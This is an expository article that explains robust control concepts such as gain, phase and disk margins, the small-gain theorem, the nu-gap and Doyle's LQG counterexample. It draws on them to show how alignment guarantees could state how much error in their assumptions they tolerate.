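# Robust control, stability margins and condition numbers as models for stating alignment guarantees

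## What does it mean for a guarantee to tolerate wrong assumptions?

Engineers design an automatic controller, such as an autopilot or a thermostat, from a mathematical model of the system it will control, and the model is always somewhat wrong. Robust control is the part of control engineering that deals with this mismatch. The entry *robust control* (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as control that keeps a system's properties within a prescribed area as long as the system or the controller departs from the design assumptions by no more than a predetermined amount. Numerical analysis, the study of methods for computing approximate answers, has a separate theory of how errors in a problem's data affect its solution. Both fields offer ways to quantify how wrong an assumption may be.

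AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Some alignment researchers now prove guarantees, which are theorems of the form "if A, then C". C is the claim that an AI system will act as people intend, or will avoid some specified harm. A is a list of assumptions about the system, the world it acts in, and often the people whose wishes it should serve. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes one ambitious family of guarantees, built from three parts: a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (a description of the effects that people will accept) and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification. The proof holds relative to the world model, so it does not guarantee that the system will meet the specification if the real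 world differs from the model.

A guarantee of the form "if A, then B" supports no conclusion about B when A is false, even if A is off by only one part in a million. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification, the most rigorous kind of proof about software, as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", so the guarantee applies only when those assumptions hold. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of two redundant components, such as two sensors that detect obstacles for a self-driving car. If each fails once in a thousand cases and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. If the failures instead have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because fog troubles both sensors, they fail together about once in ten thousand cases, a hundred times as often. The original theorem is still true, but it gives no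 way to work out how much the correlation raises the failure rate.

Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) opens by saying that all theory depends on assumptions which are "not quite true". Solow held that the skill lies in simplifying so that the results are not very sensitive to the simplification, and he called an assumption "crucial" when the conclusions do depend on it sensitively. A tolerance statement quantifies this sensitivity, and writing one requires answering several separate questions.

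The margin is the size of the smallest error in the assumptions that makes the conclusion C fail. Smaller errors can still make C worse, and the amplification factor is the most error in C that one unit of error in an assumption can cause. When an observation disagrees with the model, the backward error is the distance from the assumption to the nearest version of it that would account for the observation. These three numbers are defined only after someone has chosen which errors count and how to measure their size. The nominal model is the exact description that the proof or design assumes, and the perturbation class is the set of departures from it that the guarantee covers.

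### The vocabulary of feedback and of reward

In a feedback loop, a device repeatedly measures some quantity, compares it with the desired value and applies a correction computed from the difference. Engineers call the thing under control the plant and the part that computes the corrections the controller. *Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) opens with the example of the Keck telescope in Hawaii, then under construction. The plant is its 10-metre mirror, made of 36 hexagonal segments. Sensors measure how far neighbouring segments have slipped out of line, and three actuators behind each segment push it back. The designers' knowledge of the plant is imperfect because gravity pulls on the mirror in a new direction as the telescope turns, the air temperature changes during the night, the wind gusts, and no one can model the moving parts exactly.

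Researchers who study learning agents use different terms for much the same arrangement. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state, so a controller is a policy. A reward function represents a goal by giving states and actions a numerical score. Regret is how much less true reward a policy gets than the best available policy. For the telescope, a reward function might subtract points for every micrometre of misalignment, and a controller's regret would be how many more points it loses than the best possible controller.

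### One loop with one number to get wrong

The smallest useful example has a state that is a single number, x, such as the deviation of a temperature from its desired value. It changes from one time step to the next by the rule

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where u is the controller's correction, w is an outside disturbance and a is a fixed property of the plant. The nominal model has a = 1.2 and no disturbance. Left alone, such a plant drifts away from zero, growing by 20% a step. The controller applies u = −x, which cancels most of the deviation each time, and what remains is

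x(t+1) = (a − 1)·x(t) + w(t).

With a = 1.2, the closed-loop factor a − 1 is 0.2, so a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.2, then 0.04, then 0.008. This gives the theorem that if a = 1.2 and w = 0, the state goes to zero.

The state shrinks as long as the closed-loop factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, so a must lie strictly between 0 and 2. From the nominal 1.2, a can therefore rise by anything less than 0.8 or fall by anything less than 1.2. The margin is the size of the smallest error that stops the state from shrinking, so it is 0.8. When a is exactly 2, the factor is 1 and a deviation of 1 stays at 1 for ever; above 2 it grows. The value of a can also vary from step to step, as long as it stays at least a fixed distance inside the range. Doyle and colleagues define a stability margin in the same way for general feedback systems. They enlarge the set of possible plants around the nominal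 one and take the largest size at which the controller still stabilises every plant in the set.

To find the amplification factor, suppose that a is still 1.2 but that w, which was assumed to be zero, can be anything up to 1 in size. The worst case is a disturbance that pushes in the same direction at full strength at every step. Each push shrinks to a fifth of its size with every further step, so the total approaches 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the state starts at zero, a bounded disturbance therefore moves it by at most 1.25 times the disturbance's maximum size.

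The numbers 1.25 and 0.8 are reciprocals because both depend on how strongly the loop amplifies disturbances. If the true value of a exceeds the nominal one by d, the plant receives an extra push of d·x at every step, which acts like a disturbance of that size. The loop amplifies this push by a factor of up to 1.25, and the larger state produces a larger push. When d reaches 0.8, d times 1.25 equals 1 and the process sustains itself. A loop that amplifies disturbances strongly therefore tolerates little error in its model, which is why the two numbers so often appear together, although they measure different things.

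Both numbers also depend on the true plant. The table shows results for the same controller as a moves away from its nominal value. The last column gives the regret when the state starts at x = 1, there is no disturbance, and the reward at each step is −x². Regret is measured against the best policy, which knows the true a and would bring the state to zero in one step.

| True value of a | Closed-loop factor | Margin left | Amplification of a disturbance | Regret |
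|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.96 |
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 1.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 49 |

At a = 1.9 the state still goes to zero, so the theorem's conclusion holds. But a disturbance has eight times the effect the designer calculated, and the regret is about a hundred times what it was. Checking only whether the loop is stable would reveal neither change.

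MathWorks' *Robustness and Worst-Case Analysis*, the documentation of a widely used design package, plots this relation as a curve. The curve shows a system's worst amplification against the amount of error in its model, where 1 is the range of error the designer specified. In the example, the amplification is about 1 with no error, 1.2 at the specified range and 2.5 at twice that range. It becomes infinite at about 2.3 times the range, which is the margin for stability. The margin for keeping the amplification below 1.8 is smaller, about 1.7. Similarly, the one-state loop has a margin of 0.8 for stability but only 0.3 for the stricter claim that "no disturbance has more than double its own effect". Each margin applies to a particular conclusion, so a guarantee may have a large margin for a weak conclusion and almost none for the conclusion people care about.

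### Working backwards from an observation

So far we have assumed a true value for a. Suppose instead that someone watches the loop and sees the state go from 1 to 0.5 in a step without disturbance, where the nominal model predicted 0.2. Higham (2020), in *What Is Backward Error?*, distinguishes two ways to measure such a discrepancy. The forward error is the distance between the answer obtained and the right answer, here 0.3. The backward error is the smallest change to the problem's data that would make the answer obtained exactly right. Setting a = 1.5 explains the observed step exactly, so the backward error is also 0.3, which is within the margin of 0.8.

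The two figures agree only because the state started at 1. If it had gone from 0.1 to 0.05, the prediction would have missed by 0.03, but the change in a needed to explain the step would still be 0.3. The backward error is more useful for deciding whether the guarantee still holds, because it has the same units as the margin and can be compared with it directly.

If disturbances are possible, however, a one-off push of 0.3 explains the first step equally well with a unchanged at 1.2. A second step would help to separate the two explanations, since a = 1.5 predicts 0.25 next and the one-off push predicts 0.1. The backward error can also understate how wrong the assumptions are, because it is the smallest change that fits. If disturbances of up to 0.6 are possible, the single step from 1 to 0.5 is compatible with any a from 0.9 to 2.1, and the top of that range lies beyond the margin.

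Sometimes no permitted change to the model reproduces the observed behavior. If the state goes from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.1 without disturbance, no constant a produces both steps. Higham notes that for some problems a backward error does not exist, because no permitted change reproduces the answer. In a feedback loop, such a mismatch is evidence that the perturbation class is too small. Doyle and colleagues ask that a model, together with its allowance for error, be able to produce every input-output pair the experimenters have observed.

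### Which errors count, and in what measure

The margin of 0.8 covers only errors in the value of a. Suppose that a is exactly 1.2 but the controller receives its measurement one step late, so that u(t) = −x(t−1). If the state has been at 1 for two steps, it then goes through 0.2, −0.76, −1.11, −0.57, 0.42 and 1.08, and it keeps oscillating without ever dying out. A single step of delay therefore makes the theorem's conclusion fail, even though the loop tolerates a 67% error in its one parameter, and no study of a would have revealed this.

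Control engineers distinguish errors in a model's known parameters from effects that the model leaves out. IEEE's *Robustness*, an introductory article, calls the first kind parametric and the second unstructured. Doyle and colleagues hold that every model used in feedback design should allow for some unstructured error. They represent this error by a large, simply shaped set of possible plants around the nominal one, which keeps the mathematics tractable. They acknowledge that this approach is conservative, because the controller must also cope with plants in the set that could never occur.

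Conservatism appears even in the one-state loop. The controller works for every a between 0 and 2, but a margin of 0.8 on either side of 1.2 covers only the values from 0.4 to 2. If the designer had chosen a nominal value of 1, the same controller on the same plant would have had a margin of 1, which covers the whole range. An exercise in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives a more extreme example. Its loop is stable for every value of one parameter below 10, but the standard test, centred on a nominal value of zero, certifies only the values between −10 and 10. A small margin can therefore result from a poorly chosen description of the errors as well as from a fragile system.

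The measure of distance matters just as much, and predictive accuracy, the obvious choice for an AI system, can be a bad one. If the plant's true a is 2.1, the controller cannot stabilise it. Yet when the state is 0.01, the nominal model's next prediction is wrong by only 0.009, so the model would pass a test of predictive accuracy. The state's deviation from zero still grows by 10% a step, and after fifty steps it is above 1. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of the learned predictors that some AI systems use for planning, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish their safety, since errors can spread through planning and action into unsafe decisions.

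Many of the assumptions behind alignment guarantees have no established unit for measuring how wrong they are. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided that the roads stay as they were during the test. But human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and the inference may then fail. To state a margin for that claim, someone would have to decide how to measure a change in other people's driving, then find out how large a change the car can tolerate.

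## How do control engineers state how wrong a model may be?

In the one-state loop, a range of values for *a* was enough to describe the model's errors. Most plants need a more detailed description, because a model can be accurate for slow changes and badly wrong for fast ones. Control engineers therefore describe both the model and its errors at each frequency.

When a sine wave enters a stable linear system, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, usually with a different height and some delay. The output's height divided by the input's is the gain at that frequency. The phase is the shift between the two waves in degrees, where 360 degrees is a full cycle. The gain and phase at every frequency make up the frequency response. Engineers compute it from the system's transfer function, a formula in a variable s. They replace s with jω, where j is the square root of −1 and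 ω is the frequency in radians per second. The result is a complex number whose magnitude is the gain and whose angle is the phase. For example, the plant 100/(s+1) has a gain of 100 for very slow waves. At 1 radian per second, its gain is 71 and its output lags by 45 degrees.

### Gain margin and phase margin

Suppose an engineer cuts a feedback loop at one point and sends a sine wave through the controller K and the plant P. The loop transfer function L = PK describes the wave that comes back, which the loop then subtracts. If L equals −1 at some frequency, subtracting the returned wave is the same as adding the original. Once the engineer closes the cut, the wave continues with no outside input, and the loop is on the edge of instability.

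The Nyquist criterion extends this idea into a complete test, using the curve that L traces in the complex plane as ω runs over all positive and negative frequencies. If L is stable, the closed loop is stable exactly when the curve does not encircle the point −1. If L has unstable poles, which correspond to motions that grow without any input, the curve must encircle −1 counterclockwise once for each pole. NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025), a set of workshop lectures, derives most of the results below from this criterion.

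The gain margin is the range of factors by which the plant's gain can change before the loop becomes unstable, with the phase held fixed. The phase margin is the largest extra lag the loop can take with the gain held fixed. In the one-state loop, the gain factor can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 2.2, and the phase margin is 53 degrees. For a wave that repeats every 6.8 steps, one step of delay is 53 degrees of the cycle, which uses up the whole phase margin. The oscillation in the delay example repeated at this rate, which is why a single step of delay did so much damage.

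*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) gives a continuous-time example. The loop L = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10) stays stable until its gain rises by a factor of 3.6, when it begins to oscillate at 3.16 radians per second. Its phase margin is 29.1 degrees at 1.78 radians per second, so it can tolerate a delay of about 0.29 seconds. Typical design rules, including those in aircraft standards, specify margins of a factor of 2 in gain and 45 degrees in phase.

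### A small error in gain and phase together

A real plant usually differs from its model in gain and phase at once. Seiler and colleagues compare measured responses from many hard disk drives, supplied by Seagate, with the simple model used for control design. The model matches the drives up to about 2 or 3 units on a rescaled frequency axis, and beyond that it differs from them in both gain and phase.

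A loop can have good gain and phase margins and still become unstable when gain and lag are both slightly off. Seiler and colleagues constructed a seventh-order loop that tolerates any gain factor from 0.2 to 2.1, or any added lag up to 45 degrees, if only one of them changes. According to its formula, the loop reaches the edge of instability when the gain is about 10% too high and the lag is about 5 degrees too large. The gain margin depends only on where the curve of L crosses the horizontal axis, and the phase margin only on where it crosses the circle of radius 1. This loop's curve passes close to −1 between those crossings.

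Engineers who shaped loops by hand rarely met the problem, because their controllers had too few adjustable parameters to produce such a curve. Automated design over a rich class of controllers is riskier, since an optimiser can improve both separate margins while making the combined one worse. (Optimising performance with no margin in view can fail too, as Doyle showed in 1978.)

The disk margin covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. These changes are modeled by multiplying L by a complex number f, whose magnitude changes the gain and whose angle changes the phase. In the symmetric version, f = (1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), where δ is any complex number with magnitude below a limit α. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable for every such f. For the loop with a gain margin of 3.6 and a phase margin of 29.1 degrees, it is 0.46. That loop is guaranteed to stay stable if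 the gain alone changes by a factor between 0.63 and 1.59, if the phase alone lags by up to 25.8 degrees, or if both change together within the disk of allowed f.

These ranges are narrower than the separate margins because the guarantee is stronger. The calculation also gives the error that makes the loop unstable, which here is a 23% rise in gain together with a 23-degree lag at 1.94 radians per second. An engineer can compute the same margin at each frequency and compare it with the model's accuracy there. For the disk drives, a 45-degree margin may be enough for a slow controller that operates at frequencies where the model is accurate, but too little for a faster one.

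### Sensitivity, and the largest amplification

Two functions of L describe most of what feedback does to errors:

S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L).

The sensitivity function S is the factor by which feedback changes the effect of a disturbance on the plant's output. Where the magnitude of S is 0.1, feedback removes nine tenths of the effect, and where it is 2, feedback doubles it. S also determines how much small errors in the model of the plant, P, matter. Åström and Murray (2008, *Robust Performance*) show that a small relative change in P causes a relative change S times as large in the plant's response to load disturbances, such as a hill for a car on cruise control.

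The complementary sensitivity T describes how the output follows commands and how measurement noise reaches it. Since S + T = 1, no controller can make both small at the same frequency, a constraint that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Control Systems* (2010) calls fundamental. Designers usually keep S small at low frequencies, where most disturbances lie, and T small at high frequencies, where noise is worst and models are least accurate.

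The size of 1 + L is the distance from L to the critical point −1, so the peak of S is the reciprocal of the shortest distance between the curve and −1. If the peak is 2, the curve never comes within 0.5 of −1. Any crossing of the horizontal axis between −1 and 0 is then at −0.5 or closer to 0, so the gain can at least double before the crossing reaches −1. Two points on the unit circle that are 0.5 apart are separated by an angle of 2·arcsin(0.25), or about 29 degrees. A peak of 2 in S therefore guarantees a gain margin of at least 2 and a phase margin of at least 29 degrees. In the seventh-order loop the peak is about 8, so the curve passes within about 0.13 of −1, which the separate margins did not show.

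The peak gain of a stable system S over all frequencies is its H-infinity norm, written ‖S‖∞. It is also the largest factor by which the system can amplify any input signal, where a signal's size is the square root of its energy (its square added up over time). Sampling the gain at a set of frequencies can underestimate the norm. Bernharsson and Åström, in *Robust Control, H∞, ν and Glover-McFarlane*, give a system with two inputs and two outputs whose norm is 50.25. A sweep over 400 frequencies finds a maximum of 43.53, because the sharpest peak falls between the sampled points. A better algorithm uses the eigenvalues of a matrix to test whether the norm is below a proposed value, and narrows the answer down by bisection.

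### The small-gain theorem

The same norm gives a margin for errors that the designer knows almost nothing about except their size. Engineers draw the system as two stable blocks in a loop, each feeding its output to the other. Block M contains everything the designer knows, including the plant model and the controller, and block Δ contains the unknown error. The small-gain theorem guarantees that the loop is stable if ‖M‖∞ times ‖Δ‖∞ is less than 1. University of Toronto lecture notes place the theorem among work by Zames, Sandberg and others in the 1960s.

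For linear systems, the proof uses Nyquist's criterion. The gain of MΔ is below 1 at every frequency, so its curve stays inside the unit circle and cannot encircle the critical point. Since M and Δ are both stable, the closed loop is stable too. Intuitively, any signal shrinks with each trip around the loop.

NASA's lectures also prove the converse, by constructing an error that breaks the loop:

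1. Find the frequency ω₀ at which the gain of M is largest.
2. Compute δ₀ = 1/M(jω₀), a complex number of size 1/‖M‖∞.
3. Build a stable system Δ that equals δ₀ at ω₀ and is no larger at any other frequency. A constant gain of size |δ₀| followed by a suitable delay will do.
4. At ω₀, M and Δ now multiply to exactly 1, so a wave at that frequency returns unchanged and never dies out.

For this perturbation class, the margin is therefore exactly 1/‖M‖∞. In the one-state loop, M is the path from an extra push on the state to the state itself, and its norm is 1.25. This gives the margin of 0.8 found earlier, and the worst error is a constant one that raises a to 2. An engineer can also insert the constructed Δ into a detailed nonlinear simulation to see how the system responds.

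Control engineers apply the theorem to a plant model by writing the true plant as P(1 + Δ), where Δ is the relative error at each frequency. The known part of the loop is then −T. The loop stays stable for every stable Δ smaller than 1/|T| at every frequency. If |T| peaks at 2, any stable relative error below 50% at all frequencies leaves the loop stable, but some stable error of exactly 50% makes it unstable. This bound covers changes in gain alone by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and changes in phase alone of up to 29 degrees, which Åström and Murray round to 30.

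The tolerance can vary widely with frequency. In Åström and Murray's cruise control example, T peaks at 1.14, so the error at that frequency must stay below 87% of the model's response. At 5 radians per second, T is only 0.195, so the error can be up to 5.1 times the model's response. The designer does not need an accurate model of the car's transmission at high frequencies, since the controller hardly acts there.

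NASA's lectures give a case in which the usual rule of thumb, a phase margin of at least 45 degrees, is not enough. The plant is 5/(s+2), and the designer allows a model error of 10% at low frequencies, growing steadily above 2 radians per second. A slow controller has a phase margin of 91 degrees and tolerates 3.3 times the specified error. A faster one has a phase margin of 76 degrees but does not tolerate the specified error. At its worst-case frequency, 199 radians per second, the specification allows an error almost ten times the size of the model's response, and an error 70% of that allowed size is enough to start a sustained oscillation. The phase margin does not depend on how uncertain the model is at that frequency.

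### Several errors in different places

A plant with several inputs can have errors in all of them at once. Seiler and colleagues discuss a simplified spinning satellite with two inputs and two outputs. If only one input is perturbed, the loop is stable for any positive gain and has a phase margin of 90 degrees. But it becomes unstable if one input's gain is 10% too low and the other's is 10% too high.

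The algebra shows why. Let f₁ and f₂ be the factors by which the two input gains are off. For positive factors, the loop is stable exactly when

f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) > 0.

If either factor is exactly 1, the second term vanishes and the other factor can take any positive value. If the factors are 0.9 and 1.1, the two terms are 0.99 and −1, so their sum is negative. Testing one assumption at a time, with all the others exactly right, therefore gives no information about the second term.

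The small-gain theorem also applies to systems with several inputs and outputs, where the gain at each frequency is the largest over all combinations of inputs. For the satellite it gives a margin of 0.0995, so the test detects the problem. But the theorem treats Δ as a full matrix, in which an error in any channel can affect any other, and the actual errors often have more structure. Lall (2001), in *LFTs and robustness*, names two common sources of this structure: separate uncertain parameters, and separate subsystems that each have their own error. Δ then has nonzero entries only in blocks along its diagonal.

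Ignoring this structure can make the calculated margin far too small. Suppose that the known part M turns a signal in channel 2 into one ten times as large in channel 1, and a signal in channel 1 into one a tenth as large in channel 2. If an error feeds a tenth of channel 1's output back into channel 2, the signal sustains itself, since 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the unstructured margin is 0.1. If each channel can only have its own error, a signal must pass through both errors, δ₁ and δ₂, and both known gains. The round trip multiplies it by 10 × 0.1 × δ₁ × δ₂, so at least one error must reach size 1 before the loop fails, and the structured margin is 1, ten times the unstructured one.

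The structured singular value, usually written μ, replaces the gain of M in this calculation. At each frequency, μ(M) is 1 divided by the size of the smallest Δ of the permitted structure that lets some signal return unchanged around the loop, which happens when det(I − MΔ) = 0. The margin for the whole system is 1 divided by the peak of μ over all frequencies. Exact values of μ are hard to compute, so software works with upper and lower bounds.

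Accounting for the structure of the errors still leaves the satellite with a small margin. If both input gains can vary independently, each must stay between 0.905 and 1.105. Seiler and colleagues also analysed a controller for an aircraft's pitch and vertical acceleration. With an error only at the plant's input, the guaranteed gain range runs from 0.442 to 2.263. When they kept the same controller and nominal model but added independent errors in the modelled vertical force and pitching moment, the range shrank to between 0.648 and 1.544. Any published margin should therefore be accompanied by a list of where errors were allowed.

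An error's known structure can also include limits on its phase. LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* gives the example of an error whose phase is known to be within 30 degrees of zero. The small-gain test uses only the error's size, so it may indicate possible instability even when no such error could cause it.

A correct stability margin does not rule out poor behaviour. Bernhardsson and Åström use Skogestad's example of a distillation column, in which the nominal design responds smoothly and keeps its two outputs independent. If one input valve delivers 20% too much and the other 20% too little, the loop remains stable but its outputs overshoot by 500%. The plant responds 142 times as strongly to one combination of inputs as to another, and the controller relies on cancelling this difference exactly.

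### Which plants count as close?

All these margins depend on how we measure the distance between the model and the true plant. Comparing their outputs for the same input can be badly misleading, as two pairs of systems in Åström and Murray's textbook show.

Without feedback, the output of the plant 100/(s+1) settles when given a constant input, while the output of 100/(s−1) grows without limit. Under unit feedback, where the controller feeds the plant the difference between the desired and actual output, they become 100/(s+101) and 100/(s+99). Both then settle within a few hundredths of a second, and their responses are almost identical.

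The plants 100/(s+1) and 100/((s+1)(0.025s+1)²) show the reverse. They respond almost identically to a constant input, because the second only adds two lags of 0.025 seconds each to a response that takes several seconds. Under unit feedback, however, only the first is stable, because the feedback acts so fast that the lags are no longer negligible.

*When are two systems similar?*, in JuliaControl's software documentation, adds simulated noise to the first plant's outputs and finds that the data would barely be enough to tell it from its slower counterpart. The H-infinity norm of the difference between the plants is 4.84 for the pair that behaves differently under feedback and infinite for the pair that behaves alike, so it ranks the pairs in the wrong order.

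Gap metrics measure distance in a way that suits feedback. Zames and El-Sakkary introduced the gap metric to control in 1980, and Vinnicombe derived a refinement, the nu-gap, in 1993, according to the software manual *Mu Analysis and Synthesis Toolbox* (2005). For plants with one input and one output, the nu-gap is the largest value over all frequencies of

|P₁ − P₂| / √((1 + |P₁|²)(1 + |P₂|²)),

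provided that the pair passes a test which counts encirclements, much as in Nyquist's criterion. If the pair fails the test, the nu-gap is set to 1, its maximum. When both plants have very high gain, the denominator is large and even a big difference contributes little, because strong feedback would mask it. Differences count most near the frequency at which the gain is about 1, where the loop is most exposed.

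The nu-gap between 100/(s+1) and 100/(s−1) is 0.02. For the other pair, Åström and Murray give 0.98. Frank (2018), in *Control Theory Tutorial*, recomputed it as 0.89 and could not explain the discrepancy. JuliaControl's software and direct evaluation of the formula also give 0.89. Both values are far above the limit of 1/3 that Vinnicombe recommended for reasonable robustness, so the discrepancy does not change the conclusion about the pair.

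To judge how much model error a controller can tolerate, engineers need a stability margin they can compare with the nu-gap. This margin, usually written b, also lies between 0 and 1. The central theorem, as Bernhardsson and Åström state it, is that a controller that stabilises one plant with margin b also stabilises every plant whose nu-gap from it is less than b. For 100/(s+1) under unit feedback, b is 0.71, so the theorem guarantees stability for the plant at distance 0.02. It does not guarantee stability for the one at 0.89, which is in fact unstable with the same feedback.

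The margin also declines gradually. In Frank's version of the bound, the new plant's margin is at least the old margin minus the nu-gap. For 100/(s−1), this guarantees a margin of at least 0.69, and the actual margin is 0.70.

The nu-gap depends on the units chosen for inputs and outputs, and a different controller can make a large nu-gap harmless. According to JuliaControl, reducing the feedback gain from 1 to 0.2 stabilises the plant with the two extra lags, with a phase margin of 47 degrees. Lanzon and Papageorgiou (2009), in *Distance Measures for Uncertain Linear Systems*, place the nu-gap in a larger family of measures, in which each description of the possible errors has its own distance and matching margin.

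### Gradual degradation in nonlinear systems

The results so far mostly concern linear systems, in which doubling a disturbance doubles its effect, so one amplification factor can describe disturbances of every size. In a nonlinear system, the factor may depend on the size. For example, if a state x changes at the rate −x³ + u, where u is a constant disturbance, it settles where x³ = u. A disturbance of 0.001 moves the state by 0.1, a hundred times the size of the disturbance, while a disturbance of 1,000 moves it by only 10. The function u^(1/3) describes both cases, which no single number can do.

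Input-to-state stability, which Sontag introduced in 1989, replaces the number by such a function. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, presents it as the nonlinear generalisation of a finite gain. The definition also covers the starting state, since a system may take time to recover from a bad start. In the form given by Grüne (2004), in *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property*, a system has the property if its state x(t) always satisfies

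|x(t)| ≤ max{ β(|x(0)|, t), ρ(largest |u|) }.

The function β grows with the size of the initial state and falls to zero over time. The function ρ is zero when there is no disturbance and rises continuously with the disturbance. A small disturbance can therefore have only a small lasting effect. In the one-state loop, |x(t)| is at most 0.2ᵗ·|x(0)| plus 1.25 times the largest disturbance. A sum of two terms is at most twice the larger one, so doubling both terms makes this bound fit the definition.

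A loop can be stable without disturbances and still not be input-to-state stable. For example, an error in a acts on the one-state loop as a disturbance w that multiplies the state, giving x(t+1) = 0.2·x(t) + w·x(t). If w stays at 1, above the margin of 0.8, the state grows by 20% a step forever, and no function ρ can bound it. Input-to-state stability rules out such unbounded growth for every disturbance that the definition covers.

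The property can still be too weak to use. A proof may show that suitable functions β and ρ exist without giving their values, and the definition allows a ρ that reaches a million for a disturbance of 0.01. Grüne (2002) addressed this with a stricter variant, in which a simple one-dimensional system generates β and also governs how the effects of past disturbances fade. He used it to derive numerical stability margins for nonlinear systems and a quantitative version of the small-gain theorem.

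## What happened when controllers were proved optimal or stable without a margin?

Proving that a controller is optimal for its nominal model, or that it keeps that model stable, does not guarantee any margin. Control engineers learned this from controllers that had such proofs and still failed under tiny errors.

### The optimal regulator and its estimator

The linear-quadratic regulator is a feedback rule for a linear plant. The designer specifies a sum, over time, of squared deviations of the plant's state and squared corrections, and the regulator minimises that sum. It needs an exact measurement of every state variable.

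The regulator has generous margins, even though its cost includes no term for robustness. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1983) summarise these margins in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators*. The loop stays stable if the gain changes by any factor above one half, or if the phase shifts by less than 60 degrees. The equation for the optimal gains implies that the magnitude of S is at most 1 at every frequency, so the curve of L never comes closer than 1 to −1. The curve can therefore cross the negative axis only at −2 or further left. The gain would have to halve before a crossing reached −1, and it can rise without limit. Points on the unit circle at a distance of 1 from −1 are 60 degrees away from it, which gives the phase margin.

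Tsitsiklis and Athans showed that both margins also hold for nonlinear plants if the correction enters the plant's equations linearly and its cost is quadratic. If the cost grows with the fourth power of the correction, their theorem covers gain reductions of only up to 25%, and with the tenth power only up to 10%. They also warned that the results hold only if the controller measures all state variables exactly.

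Most plants do not allow that, so engineers add a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements. The filter runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and corrects the model's state whenever the predicted and actual measurements differ. Feeding the estimate to the regulator gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which is optimal if the model is exact and the noise has the assumed statistics. Whether LQG controllers had any guaranteed margins was an open question until 1978. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose whole abstract is "There are none," gave a counterexample showing that they have no guaranteed margins.

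Doyle's plant has two state variables and one measurement, y:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v

The prime denotes a rate of change, w is a disturbance of intensity σ, and v is measurement noise of intensity 1. The true gain is m, but the controller is designed for a gain of 1. The aim is to minimise the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal regulator multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by −f, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects both estimates by d times the prediction error, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

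The growth rates of the closed loop are the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial, and the loop can be stable only if all the polynomial's coefficients are positive. Two of them depend on m:

- the constant term, 1 + (1 − m)·d·f
- the linear term, d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)·d·f

The constant term reaches zero when m = 1 + 1/(df). If q and σ are both 1, then d and f are about 4.24, and a gain 5.6% above nominal makes the loop unstable. If q and σ are both 60, then d and f are 10, and the limit is exactly 1% above nominal. Raising q and σ further makes this limit arbitrarily small. Lowering them hardly helps, because d and f always exceed 4, which keeps the limit for this plant below 6.25%.

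The loop can be stable only if every coefficient is positive, so the linear term limits how far the gain can fall. But positive coefficients don't guarantee stability. With q = σ = 1, the linear term stays positive down to m = 0.875, while the full stability test shows that the loop is unstable below m = 0.921.

The table compares several controllers for this plant.

| Controller | Lowest stable gain | Highest stable gain | Phase margin |
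|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator with both states measured, q = 1 | 0.47 | no limit | 62° |
| LQG, q = σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 9° |
| LQG, q = σ = 60 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 23° |
| LQG with fictitious noise of 10⁶ at the input, q = 1 | 0.52 | 6.05 | 51° |
| Hand-tuned PID | 0.33 | no limit | 46° |

PID control, the standard industrial method, combines the measured error with its integral and its rate of change. It uses the same single measurement as LQG and still tolerates large errors in the gain, so the plant does not cause LQG's narrow margins. In the two LQG rows, raising q and σ from 1 to 60 improves the phase margin but shrinks the gain margin. An engineer who checked only the phase margin would therefore prefer the design that tolerates smaller gain errors.

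The problem comes from the filter, whose model of the plant uses m = 1. When the true gain differs, the filter mispredicts the effect of every control input, and the regulator responds to the wrong estimate. A larger q makes the regulator respond more strongly, and a larger σ makes the filter correct its estimates more strongly. Doyle remarked that both changes were often regarded in control folklore as ways to improve sensitivity. He added that plants that are stable without feedback can have the same problem, so engineers have to test the margins of each LQG design.

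He also suggested a repair, which engineers developed into loop transfer recovery. The designer calculates the filter as if extra noise entered at the plant's input, where the gain error acts. The fictitious noise in the table's fourth row restores most of the regulator's tolerance, and an intensity of 10¹² allows any gain from 0.474 to more than 160. However, the filter is no longer optimal for the real noise. The fictitious noise must also enter in the right place. If it enters both states equally, as in Doyle's example, an intensity of 10¹² leaves an upper margin of less than one part in a million.

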